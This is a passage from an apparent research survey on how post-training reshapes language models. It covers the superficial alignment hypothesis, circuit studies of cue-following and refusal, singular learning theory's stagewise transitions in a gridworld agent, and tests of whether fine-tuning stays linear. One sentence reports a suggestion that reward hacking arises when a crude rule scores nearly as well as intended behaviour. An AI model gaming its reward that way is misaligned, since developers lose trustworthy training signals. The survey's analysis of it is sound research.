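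"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes LIMA, a LLaMa model with 65 billion parameters fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. People compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 per cent of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

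Human preference ratings tend to favor the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about style and raters respond to style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead used objective benchmarks in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step question answering. They found that performance kept improving with the number of post-training examples, following a power law, and called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that superficial changes to a base model were enough for safety and detoxification but left a gap on school mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answering.

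Some of the disagreement over the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from its loose wording. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters have variously cited the small number of examples a model needs, the small number of parameters that must change, and the possibility of controlling a model without training it. Some critics take the hypothesis to predict that performance will saturate very easily. The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that performs it.

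These results are weak evidence about mechanisms, because a few hundred examples might build a small new mechanism and a million might keep strengthening an old one. Researchers have to compare the models' internals to tell which has happened.

### Comparisons of base and post-trained models since 2025

Language models often abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B." *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports that in three of the five models examined, resetting eight attention heads to the outputs they produce without the cue reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the switched answers, across four kinds of cue. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 per cent.

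Base models already follow such cues in plain text. In chat format, most of them rarely answer correctly, so they have few correct answers to abandon, and comparing them with post-trained models in that format can make it look as if post-training created the weakness. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, it followed cues in chat format as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Without any training, adding eight turns of ordinary dialogue to the prompt raised the rate from 22 to 69 per cent on a set of questions where a post-trained model had followed the cue. Resetting six of the circuit's heads undid about half of the switches caused by dialogue turns. If context alone can make the base model use these heads, post-training can't have built them.

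The effect of cues also grew from the DPO checkpoint to the final reinforcement-learning checkpoint in 12 of 13 comparisons. For two pairs of checkpoints, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the cue-reading heads. This moved the effect of cues in each checkpoint 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's level. Copying the base model's query and output weights for the cue-following heads into a post-trained model barely changed its behaviour, so much of the difference lies outside those heads. The researchers claim only that post-training did not build the circuit they identified.

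Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, found similar continuity in how a model follows a passage in the prompt that contradicts what it has memorised. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in nine ways and searched six of the trained models for the heads most important to this behaviour. Each search recovered seven or eight of the original model's top eight heads, while a search on a matched memory task recovered none. Before training, they also estimated a direction in the model's activations associated with following the passage. Subtracting this direction from the DPO model removed most of its gain, and adding it to the original model produced 35 per cent of that gain without notable side effects. But the original model was already instruction-tuned, so these results concern a second round of post-training, not the step from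 base model to assistant.

Results are less uniform across several properties of the same models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) transferred activations between true and false statements to locate where Llama and Mistral models store simple facts. For Llama, the maps for base and post-trained models correlated at 0.98 or higher on almost every dataset. The direction that separates true statements from false ones also stayed much the same, but the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed. The base model's refusal direction had little effect in post-trained models, while the post-trained version worked in base models, which suggests that base models already had part of the mechanism for refusing. Factual representations transferred well from base to post-trained models but often failed to transfer from post-trained to base models. Du and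 colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and also develops new ones.

The kind of training may matter too. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added to its activations. The base model then wrote the answers, and wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

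This recovered about 76 per cent of the performance gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 per cent for models trained by SFT on another model's reasoning (a form of distillation). Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation installs new ones. The inference about reinforcement learning is better supported, although the hybrid relies on the reasoning model to choose which vector to apply and when, which may account for some of the recovered performance. Low recovery is weaker evidence for new mechanisms, since distillation might instead make many small changes that a dozen vectors can't reproduce. The two groups of models also come from different developers and had different training data. A separate dispute, about behaviour rather than mechanisms, is whether base models can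 solve the same problems given enough attempts.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that earlier studies chose tasks the base model could already do. They fine-tuned models on arithmetic and other mathematical tasks that the base models did badly. The components in the circuits mostly stayed the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. They describe the result as a new circuit made by reorganising connections.

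Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, go further and report new attention heads. In distilled models, about two-thirds of the heads in the base model's circuit for competition mathematics remained active, and many new ones joined them. Reinforcement learning added far fewer. Tests of whether the new heads matter gave mixed results. Deleting some of them from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model lowered its score on a 30-problem competition from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent, a difference of one problem. A similar deletion in the 7-billion-parameter model raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent. Deleting about ten new heads from a model that Park and colleagues had fine-tuned brought scores close to zero. But deleting heads associated with trivia questions did the same to the smaller distilled model, so such a collapse doesn't show that the deleted heads were specialised for reasoning.

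### From survival to the absence of anything new

Together, these studies are good evidence that many mechanisms survive post-training. This doesn't imply that nothing new was formed, though defenders of the re-weighting view sometimes infer that it does. A model can keep an old mechanism and acquire another, and a search that starts from the old one may never find the new one. Gupta and Gupta concede that the stability of one direction and one set of heads "cannot rule out new computation on axes we did not measure".

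The choice of tasks further weakens the inference. Counting b instead of a, or tracking boxes somewhat better than before, requires little that the base model lacks, so we would expect re-weighting on these tasks even if post-training builds new mechanisms for harder ones.

Two models can also share components without doing the same computation. In Wang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the base model's circuit had similar components to the fine-tuned model's, but the base model usually got the answer wrong. The shared components must have been doing something different in the base model, or doing the same thing much less well, and counting shared heads doesn't show which. Zhou (2026) adds in *Same Targets, Different Computation* that finding a change in a model's late layers doesn't show whether that change would work on the base model's earlier computation.

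Damage from deleting heads also does not by itself show that a circuit matters. In the pretraining checkpoints examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), removing a circuit containing a tenth of the model's components sometimes did no more damage than removing the same number of random components. The random-head controls used by Gupta and colleagues and by Gupta and Gupta resolve this problem for their own circuits, but many comparisons lack such controls.

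Evidence for new mechanisms has a similar weakness, because methods for finding circuits usually keep only the components or connections that score above some threshold. If a head contributes slightly to a task in the base model and post-training makes it three times as strong, it may cross the threshold and appear only in the post-trained model's circuit, even though training has only re-weighted it. To show that a head's function is new, researchers would have to look for that function in the base model too, including in prompts and formats other than the one used after training. For example, the cue-following heads would have looked new to anyone who tested the base model only in chat format.

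Most of these comparisons also cover only the start and end of training. They can't distinguish a steady change from one that happened within a few hundred steps, and they would miss any structure that formed and later disappeared. Xu's pretraining results show that this is possible, since a model kept an ability while many of the heads behind it changed. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits through SFT and found that they kept changing, so a circuit from one checkpoint was a poor guide to later ones.

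Checkpoints can be too far apart to show how a model improves. Gupta and Gupta saved a DPO run every 160 steps, and by the first checkpoint the model had already reached about 90 per cent of its final performance. The direction they were tracking had barely turned, which fits re-weighting, but they took no measurements while most of the improvement was happening.

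## The view that post-training has stages of its own

Singular learning theory is the most developed theory behind the third view, that post-training has developmental stages of its own. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe built it for models, including neural networks, in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. It explains why a learner might keep a simple, inferior solution for a long time and then switch quickly to a better one. A recent extension covers reinforcement learning, so the theory is relevant to RLVR.

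### The local learning coefficient

Take weights w* at a local minimum of the loss G. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds G(w*) by at most ε. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as a power of ε:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

where c is a constant and there may be an extra factor involving log(1/ε). The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). If λ is 3, a tolerance ten times stricter leaves a thousandth of the volume. A low LLC means that many nearby weights do almost equally well, and a high one means that the weights have to be set precisely.

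*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives two small examples. With one weight and the loss w², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. Each further weight that needs an exact value adds another half, so d such weights give λ = d/2. The loss a²b² has two weights, but it is zero whenever either is zero. The good weights therefore form a thin cross along the two axes, and λ stays at 1/2 instead of rising to 1. λ is also 1/2 near the solutions of the earlier two-weight example, where ab had to equal 1, because those solutions form a curve and only the distance from the curve affects the loss.

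The LLC measures complexity by how precisely the weights must be set. A solution with a low LLC may still be hard for a person to understand, and Levine treats the link between LLC and ease of understanding as an open question.

### Why a worse solution can come first

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights. It starts with a prior φ(w), and after n examples the density at w is proportional to exp(−nGₙ(w))φ(w), where Gₙ is the average loss on those examples. The integral of this quantity over a region around one solution is proportional to the probability of that region. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of the integral, so the region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability.

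Watanabe proved that for large n

F = nG + λ log n,

plus smaller terms. The reasoning is short. Only weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum contribute much. They have a volume of about n^(−λ), and the data multiply the density at each by about e^(−nG). Multiplying the two and taking minus the logarithm gives the formula.

Suppose a complex solution has a loss lower by δG than a simple one, and an LLC higher by δλ. The simple solution has the lower free energy as long as nδG is less than δλ log n. The balance tips at the critical sample size n*, where

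n*/log n* = δλ/δG.

With δλ = 100 and δG = 0.1, the ratio is 1,000 and n* is about 9,100.

| Examples | Cost of the simple solution's extra loss (0.1n) | Cost of the complex solution's extra complexity (100 log n) | Lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 691 | Simple |
| 5,000 | 500 | 852 | Simple |
| 9,118 | 912 | 912 | Equal |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 990 | Complex |

The switch is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on free energy. Near the critical size, about 50 more examples shift the odds from 10 to 1 in favor of the simple solution to 10 to 1 in favor of the complex one. Before that, the complex solution has almost no weight. With a fixed kernel, by contrast, even the slowest pattern improves from the first step.

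The argument needs at least two separate minima with different losses. A lazy run has a convex loss, and all local minima of a convex loss are equally good, so this kind of transition can't happen on the near-linear view. It also doesn't happen in what statisticians call regular models, which have a single best setting of the weights. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that the distribution in these models narrows around that one solution as data accumulate.

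### From loss to regret

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula to reinforcement learning. It replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the current policy's average reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In this version, n is the number of trajectories, which are records of single attempts at the task.

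Watanabe's proof assumes that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but a reinforcement learner produces its own data and changes as it learns. Elliott and colleagues handled this by reweighting trajectories. Suppose weights w′ produced a trajectory that fell short of the optimal return by g. To estimate the regret of other weights w, they multiply g by the trajectory's probability under w and divide by its probability under w′, so a trajectory that is three times as likely under w counts three times as much. On average these estimates equal the true regret, and they proved that the free energy formula holds for a Bayesian-style distribution built from the estimates.

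The proof assumes that g is never negative, which means that no reachable trajectory can have a higher return than the optimal return from its starting point. This assumption can fail when rewards depend on chance. If an agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.6 and a coin toss that gives 1 or 0, the optimal average return is 0.6, but on average half of the tosses return 1. The assumption holds when the environment is deterministic.

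RLVR on mathematics problems probably satisfies this assumption. The policy samples tokens at random, but the environment only appends each token to the text and grades the final answer with a fixed check. A model that uses web tools with unpredictable results, or learns from a noisy judge, might violate the assumption. The derivation also assumes that some setting of the weights achieves the optimal return, which is hard to guarantee for a language model on difficult problems.

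The proof has a further condition that matters more for stages. For policies that are local but not global minima of regret, the variability of the reweighted estimates must shrink along with the difference in regret. The first assumption guarantees this only at the global minimum. Elliott and colleagues say it must be verified elsewhere, and that includes the intermediate plateaus of a staged run. A simpler version of the formula, which uses the true regret instead of its estimate, doesn't need this check.

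### Stages in a gridworld

Based on the theory, Elliott and colleagues expected regret in ordinary reinforcement learning to plateau between fast drops, and the LLC to rise at each drop. They call this pattern "opposing staircases".

They tested this with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on a 13 × 13 grid. The outer squares were walls, which left an 11 × 11 area and 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 1, multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step after the first. At γ = 0.98, a 10-step route earned 0.83 and a 20-step route 0.68. In a fraction α of episodes the cheese could be anywhere, and in the rest it was in the top-left corner.

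The agent was a network with 15 convolutional layers, a design common in image processing. It started from random weights. Training used REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them.

At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, most runs went through three phases. At first, the mouse moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Then it took a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese was on the way. Finally, it went directly to the cheese. Over 25 random seeds, the mean LLC, estimated by sampling weights around each checkpoint, was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

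The LLC did not simply duplicate regret, since the two were not linearly related across the three phases. The overall size of the weights rose steadily rather than in steps. The researchers repeated the estimates using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the second and third policies are both optimal. The LLC often still spiked at the transition between these policies, although the estimates were much noisier.

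These phases do well on the four working tests. The LLC rises quickly within a bounded interval and the policy changes with it, while the environment, objective and learning rate stay fixed. All three phases appeared in 23 of the 25 runs, although Elliott and colleagues had chosen these settings because they produced two transitions most often. The phases are weakest on the first test. The LLC shows that the geometry around the weights has changed, but nobody has identified the part of the network that produces the new policy.

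Agents trained with γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7 always skipped the second phase, as did some with γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7. The free energy formula may explain why. An intermediate solution has the lowest free energy at some sample size only if reaching it adds less complexity per unit of regret removed than the next step does. The mean LLCs rise by 98 and then by 203, so the first drop in regret would have to be at least about half as large as the second. A higher γ shrinks the first drop because wandering loses less reward. At γ = 0.99, a 20-step route earns only 0.09 less than a 10-step one, compared with 0.15 at γ = 0.98. A higher α enlarges the second drop because the cheese is more often somewhere the corner policy never goes.

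This match is only qualitative. Elliott and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the timing of transitions rather than deriving the timing from the LLCs. In that formula, raising γ from 0.97 to 0.98 delays the first transition by about 250 gradient steps.

In every run, the LLC also drifted down late in the last phase while the policy and its regret barely changed. The network's representation of the policy was apparently becoming simpler. Hoogland and colleagues' regression model likewise became simpler late in training. A change in the LLC without a change in behaviour would fail the second test.

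### Refining a policy or replacing it

Elliott and colleagues argue that a transition can replace the underlying algorithm, and that an agent may remain suboptimal because a simpler policy still has the lower free energy at that amount of data. They contrast this with what they consider the usual view, in which later policies refine and add to earlier ones and a suboptimal agent just needs better optimization or more compute.

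A training run can therefore end too early without any sign of trouble. At one point in the run Elliott and colleagues describe, the mouse competently runs to the corner and ignores any cheese that isn't on the way. With n/log n = 1,000, a policy whose regret is higher by 0.01 still has the lower free energy if its LLC is lower by more than 10. They suggest that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, may arise in a similar way when a crude rule scores almost as well as the intended behaviour.

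New policies appear quickly in the gridworld, but the results don't show whether a new algorithm replaced the old one. The final policy could be the corner policy with extra rules for moving right and down, which would also raise the LLC. To tell these apart, researchers would have to look inside the network. Elliott and colleagues propose one way to do this in future work, which is to estimate the LLC separately for each layer.

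### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The theorem describes a Bayesian learner, but developers train models by gradient descent. A Bayesian distribution can shift from one region of weights to a distant one as data arrive. Gradient descent has to get there in small steps, and nobody has proved that it makes the shift at the same point or ends up in the same place. Elliott et al. and Levine both call this an open problem.

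*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) proposed a looser connection, in which each sudden transition in gradient descent has a Bayesian counterpart between the same two regions. The evidence came from small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input. To make transitions easier to observe, the experimenters started some runs near a known solution, so these runs don't show how common transitions are from an ordinary start.

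Lee and colleagues also treat the optimizer as if it were Bayesian, derive predictions and test them. They predicted that the influence of one training example on another could change sign during training and peak at a transition. In a small network that learned to classify living things, training on "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, then hurt it while the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. When they removed an example for only a short period, the damage was greatest if that period fell during the example's predicted peak in influence.

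But that network was a deep linear network, which multiplies several weight matrices with no nonlinear step between them, and its stages can be explained without Bayesian theory. Levine describes the exact solution for a network with two such matrices. From suitable small starting weights, the strength a of each pattern in the data follows the S-shaped curve of the two-weight example, growing towards its target s at the rate 2a(s − a)/τ, where τ is a time constant. Patterns with larger targets rise sooner, and if the rises are far enough apart in time, the loss falls in steps. On each plateau between steps, the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions.

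Saddles also pose a problem for the LLC, which is defined at a local minimum. At a saddle, some nearby weights have a lower loss, so the volume V(ε) doesn't shrink to zero and the exponent has no meaning. The usual estimator still returns a number, but if the gridworld plateaus are saddles, it is unclear what the first two averages measure.

Changing the learning rate could help distinguish the two explanations. In the Bayesian account, the free energy formula puts the transition at a certain number of examples, whatever the learning rate or batch size. Escaping a saddle takes a certain amount of movement, so halving the learning rate should roughly double the number of steps. Evidence from pretraining already counts against a literal reading of the Bayesian account, because in Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads form, doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens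 needed by about 55 per cent.

### Starting from a pretrained model

The gridworld agents began with random weights, whereas post-training begins with a model that has already learned a great deal. In the Bayesian account, the prior represents this difference. For large n the prior adds only a constant to the free energy, but Elliott and colleagues note that changing the prior can delay or eliminate a transition.

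In the earlier example, suppose pretraining lowers the free energy of the simple solution by 500 relative to the complex one. The switch then comes at about 14,600 examples instead of 9,100. If pretraining instead lowers the complex solution's relative free energy by more than about 591, the complex solution has the lower free energy at every sample size and no transition occurs. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such a prior for a language model.

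Munn and Wei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, applied the free energy formula to fine-tuning. They restricted the integral to a ball around a pretrained checkpoint and measured the loss on the new task. A checkpoint with many good solutions nearby has low free energy, and in their experiments a related quantity, computed from pretraining data alone, predicted which checkpoints would adapt well. So the theory doesn't require training to start from random weights. It allows for stages if the ball contains two competing solutions, because training can then transition from one to the other. But a small learning rate or a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights shrinks the ball, making it less likely to contain a second solution.

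The pretrained model may also already have the better solution but rarely use it. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses such a case mathematically. A simple linear model is pretrained on a mixture in which a fraction p of the examples spell out their reasoning. When p is below one third, the model has difficulty with the task after pretraining alone. Reinforcement learning then trains it in rounds on its own successful answers, and it reaches perfect accuracy after a number of rounds at most proportional to log((1 − p)/p). The logarithm is 4.6 when p is 1 per cent and 6.9 when p is 0.1 per cent, so making the reasoned examples ten times rarer raises this limit by only about half. As the re-weighting view predicts, accuracy would rise quickly even though pretraining had supplied the method.

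The saddle account also implies shorter plateaus after pretraining. With a target of 1, a pattern in the deep linear network reaches half strength after (τ/2) log((1 − a₀)/a₀), where a₀ is its initial strength. This is about 3.5τ when a₀ is 0.001 and 1.1τ when a₀ is 0.1. Levine also cites a proof by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz that when a two-layer network learns a function of a few inputs, the wait before each stage depends on how many inputs it must combine at once. If the same holds for language models, post-training is most likely to produce a stage on tasks that require several pieces the base model has never put together.

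Elliott and colleagues name reinforcement learning of language models as a natural next application. Timaeus, a non-profit group that works on singular learning theory, has uploaded Pythia language models trained with group relative policy optimization, but the models alone are not a research result. Other researchers have reported phases in the reinforcement learning of language models, but these phases would support this theory only if the LLC also rose at the transitions between them.

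## Whether language model fine-tuning stays in the linear regime

Researchers can test the near-linear view by putting a fine-tuned model's weights into the first-order expansion around the pretrained weights and checking how well it predicts the model's behaviour. They can also measure how much the kernel changed during training. If the prediction is good and the kernel barely changed, training was lazy and could not have included a developmental stage. Results differ with the task, the learning rate, the length of the run and the kind of training.

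### Few-shot classification with RoBERTa

The first broad test dates from 2022 and used a model that is tiny by current standards. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 classification tasks. They gave it 16 or 64 examples per class and repeated each experiment with five random samples of examples. They then applied three criteria:

- A classifier that uses only the kernel at the pretrained weights, with no training of the network, reaches at least 90 per cent of the performance of fine-tuning.
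- The linearized model, which is the expansion evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, recovers at least 50 per cent of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The kernel's entries change by less than 2 on average, relative to their original size.

The kernel matched fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour. On SST-2, where the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, fine-tuning on 16 examples per class reached 89.0 per cent accuracy and the kernel reached 88.3. On TREC, a question-classification task whose prompt was only a colon, fine-tuning reached 80.3 per cent and the kernel 56.0. With 512 examples per class, the gap on TREC narrowed, with fine-tuning at 97.2 per cent and the kernel at 88.2.

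Malladi and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying numbers. The kernel threshold is very loose, since an entry can almost triple and still count as fixed. Nearly every task passed it, including some on which the linearized model failed for every sample of examples. The count of 8 therefore depends more on whether the expansion predicted the result than on whether the features stayed fixed.

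The linearized model's accuracy is more informative. These figures are for 64 examples per class with the Adam optimizer. The last three tasks involve judging the relation between two sentences, such as whether one follows from the other.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Linearized model | Fine-tuned model | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 93% |
| QNLI | 51.2% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 40% |
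| MNLI | 48.1% | 55.1% | 67.9% | 35% |
| SNLI | 49.8% | 56.9% | 76.9% | 26% |

With 16 examples per class, the linearized model scored 43.6 per cent on MNLI, worse than the model before any fine-tuning.

The theory predicts that a suitable prompt makes fine-tuning lazier, and the experimental results are mostly consistent with this. On QQP, a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the kernel scored 2.8 points below fine-tuning when the researchers used a prompt and 16.4 points below when they attached a new output layer instead.

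The sentence-pair tasks fit the theory less well. The kernel did poorly on MNLI and SNLI, where the model was well above chance before fine-tuning, but nearly matched fine-tuning on QNLI and RTE, where the model started near chance. So a model's initial performance on a task doesn't reliably predict whether fine-tuning will be lazy, even though the theorem's explanation of laziness assumes that the model can almost do the task already.

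### The effect of the learning rate

On AG News, a news topic classification task, the kernel did almost as well as fine-tuning with Adam, so a lazy solution was available. But the fine-tuning run did not behave like a kernel method. Malladi and colleagues explain that they chose the learning rate that gave the best accuracy. A very small rate could probably have solved the task, but the best run used a larger one and followed a more complicated path.

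So laziness depends on the training run as well as on the model and the task. Developers normally choose a learning rate for its results, and that choice may move a run out of the lazy regime even when the task doesn't require leaving it.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied the same effect in SFT. They fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each on a dataset of assistant conversations, using a range of learning rates. They measured how much the features changed by finding the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, before and after fine-tuning, and averaging the angles between the two sets. At the same training loss, models trained with higher learning rates had rotated their features further and lost more of their general abilities.

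The explanation comes from the first 100 updates of one model. Lengthening a single update lowered the loss with diminishing returns but increased the rotation roughly in proportion to the update's length. A run that reaches a given loss in large steps therefore accumulates more rotation than one that reaches it in many small steps.

The pretrained checkpoint matters too. Rofin and colleagues argue that lowering the learning rate late in pretraining leaves the model in a region where the loss curves more sharply, and that SFT from there changes the features more. The same SFT recipe could then stay fairly close to the linear regime on one checkpoint and move further from it on another.

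They describe the low-rate runs as lazy, but only relative to the other runs. Features also rotated in the low-rate runs, though less. They measured this rotation in the activations and did not test whether a linear expansion predicted the fine-tuned model.

### Making fine-tuning lazier with a penalty

The penalty that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used to encourage lazy training adds (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss. Besides limiting how far the weights can move, they bounded the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearized models. Let E be the error on the training data before fine-tuning, L a limit on how fast the outputs change with the weights, and M a limit on how fast the gradients change. After training for time t, the gap is at most

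b(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ), where b = 2L²E(4ME/λ + 1).

As λ goes to zero, this bound becomes 4L²ME²t², which grows with the square of the training time. With a penalty, the bound eventually grows only in proportion to t. Even when λ becomes very large, it approaches 2L²Et instead of zero, so it is a weak guarantee for a long training run.

The experiments used LoRA at rank 8 to fine-tune RoBERTa-base on SST-2 and on CoLA, a dataset for judging whether sentences are grammatical. The divergence in this table is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of the fine-tuned and linearized models, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

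| Penalty λ | CoLA divergence | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 divergence | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.210 | 79.7% | 0.540 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.160 | 80.2% | 0.578 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.179 | 80.2% | 0.545 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.138 | 79.6% | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.106 | 74.6% | 0.320 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 made the models noticeably more linear with almost no loss of accuracy. A penalty of 50 lowered accuracy by 5 points on CoLA and about 2 on SST-2. Weaker penalties had no consistent effect, and on SST-2 a penalty of 0.1 left the model slightly less linear than no penalty did.

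The SST-2 runs also show that the distance the weights move is a poor measure of laziness. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut that distance from 1.59 to 0.52, but the divergence fell only from 0.578 to 0.545.

These runs show that an added penalty can keep fine-tuning closer to its linear approximation, but they don't show that ordinary fine-tuning is lazy. The bound also doesn't carry over to the KL penalties common in reinforcement learning, because those limit changes in the model's predictions, not its weights.

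### A kernel that changes size but keeps its direction

In larger models, fine-tuning may change the kernel's overall size while barely changing its direction. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, found this when they fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA to judge the sentiment of financial text. The cosine similarity between the initial and later kernels, each treated as a vector, stayed above 0.99. They call this "NTK-like" behaviour.

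Strictly, a kernel that changes size violates the fixed-features condition, because the gradients have changed. But much of the near-linear view survives. Suppose the kernel at time t is exactly a(t)K, where K is the initial kernel and a(t) is a positive number. The errors r then follow

dr/dt = −ηa(t)Kr,

so a(t) acts like a change in the learning rate. The model learns the same patterns in the same order, at a varying speed. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for kernels that keep their direction only approximately. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, the theorem allows an extra term of up to about 14 per cent of the largest update that the initial kernel could produce.

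However, the argument against plateaus fails. In the earlier two-weight example, the kernel is a single positive number, so its cosine similarity with its starting value is always 1, yet the loss still has a plateau because the number grows. To rule out such a plateau, a defender of the near-linear view has to show that the kernel's size, as well as its direction, stays roughly constant.

Cosine similarity can also stay high when the model starts learning something rare much faster. Take a kernel with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, as in the earlier table of learning curves, and suppose training raises the smaller one to 0.1. The model now learns the slower pattern ten times as fast, but the cosine similarity between the old and new kernels is still 0.996. A new ability that matters for only a few examples could appear in this small-eigenvalue part of the kernel.

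These runs are also an easy case for the near-linear view. Both models had already gone through post-training, and the task was narrow.

### Linearizing full-scale SFT and RLVR

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most direct evidence on modern reasoning models. The researchers took publicly released models, linearized each around the model from which its training had started, and compared next-token predictions.

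| Starting model | Trained model | Pipeline step | KL divergence from linearized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 12.73 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 17.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | RLVR | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | RLVR | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B-Preview | RLVR | 0.052 |
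| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | RLVR | 0.042 |

The SFT divergences are very large. Qwen models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 11.9 (the natural logarithm of 150,000). If Nguyen and colleagues used natural logarithms, as is usual, the linear expansion predicts these SFT models less accurately than a uniform guess would. Neither run stayed in the linear regime.

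The RLVR figures support the near-linear view, but less strongly than the contrast with SFT suggests. A low divergence could mean that RLVR changed few of the model's predictions. In that case the untrained model would also be a good approximation, and the linear term might explain little of the improvement. The table has no baseline to rule this out. Malladi and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring what share of the improvement the linearized model recovered. For RLVR, the equivalent test would be to generate answers with the linearized model and count how many are correct.

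Small differences per token also add up over a long answer, as in the earlier example of log-probabilities. A divergence of 0.06 at every token would total 60 over 1,000 tokens. An average can also hide a few tokens where the expansion fails badly, perhaps where the model chooses how to approach a problem.

Other measurements by Nguyen and colleagues show the same pattern as the divergences. RLVR rotated the models' activations much less than SFT did. The researchers also computed the kernel for 256 examples in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using the feed-forward layers' parameters, before and after each kind of training. Most of the relative changes in the kernel were close to zero after RLVR, while the changes after SFT were much larger and more varied.

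These results don't show that SFT is generally nonlinear and RLVR generally linear. The two SFT runs, which taught models to reason at length by imitating written answers, differed from the RLVR runs in their data and starting points as well as their objective. Many of RoBERTa's few-shot runs, which were also supervised fine-tuning, were close to linear.

Nguyen and colleagues use laziness to explain why RLVR improves easy problems more than hard ones. A network with a fixed kernel learns quickly when examples that are similar under the kernel also have similar correct answers. To test this, they pretrained a small image classifier on data in which some classes were much rarer than others, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The more uneven the pretraining data, the worse the initial kernel matched the labels of the rare classes, and the longer the network took to learn them. They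 report that in language models, too, problems that fit the kernel poorly are harder to learn.

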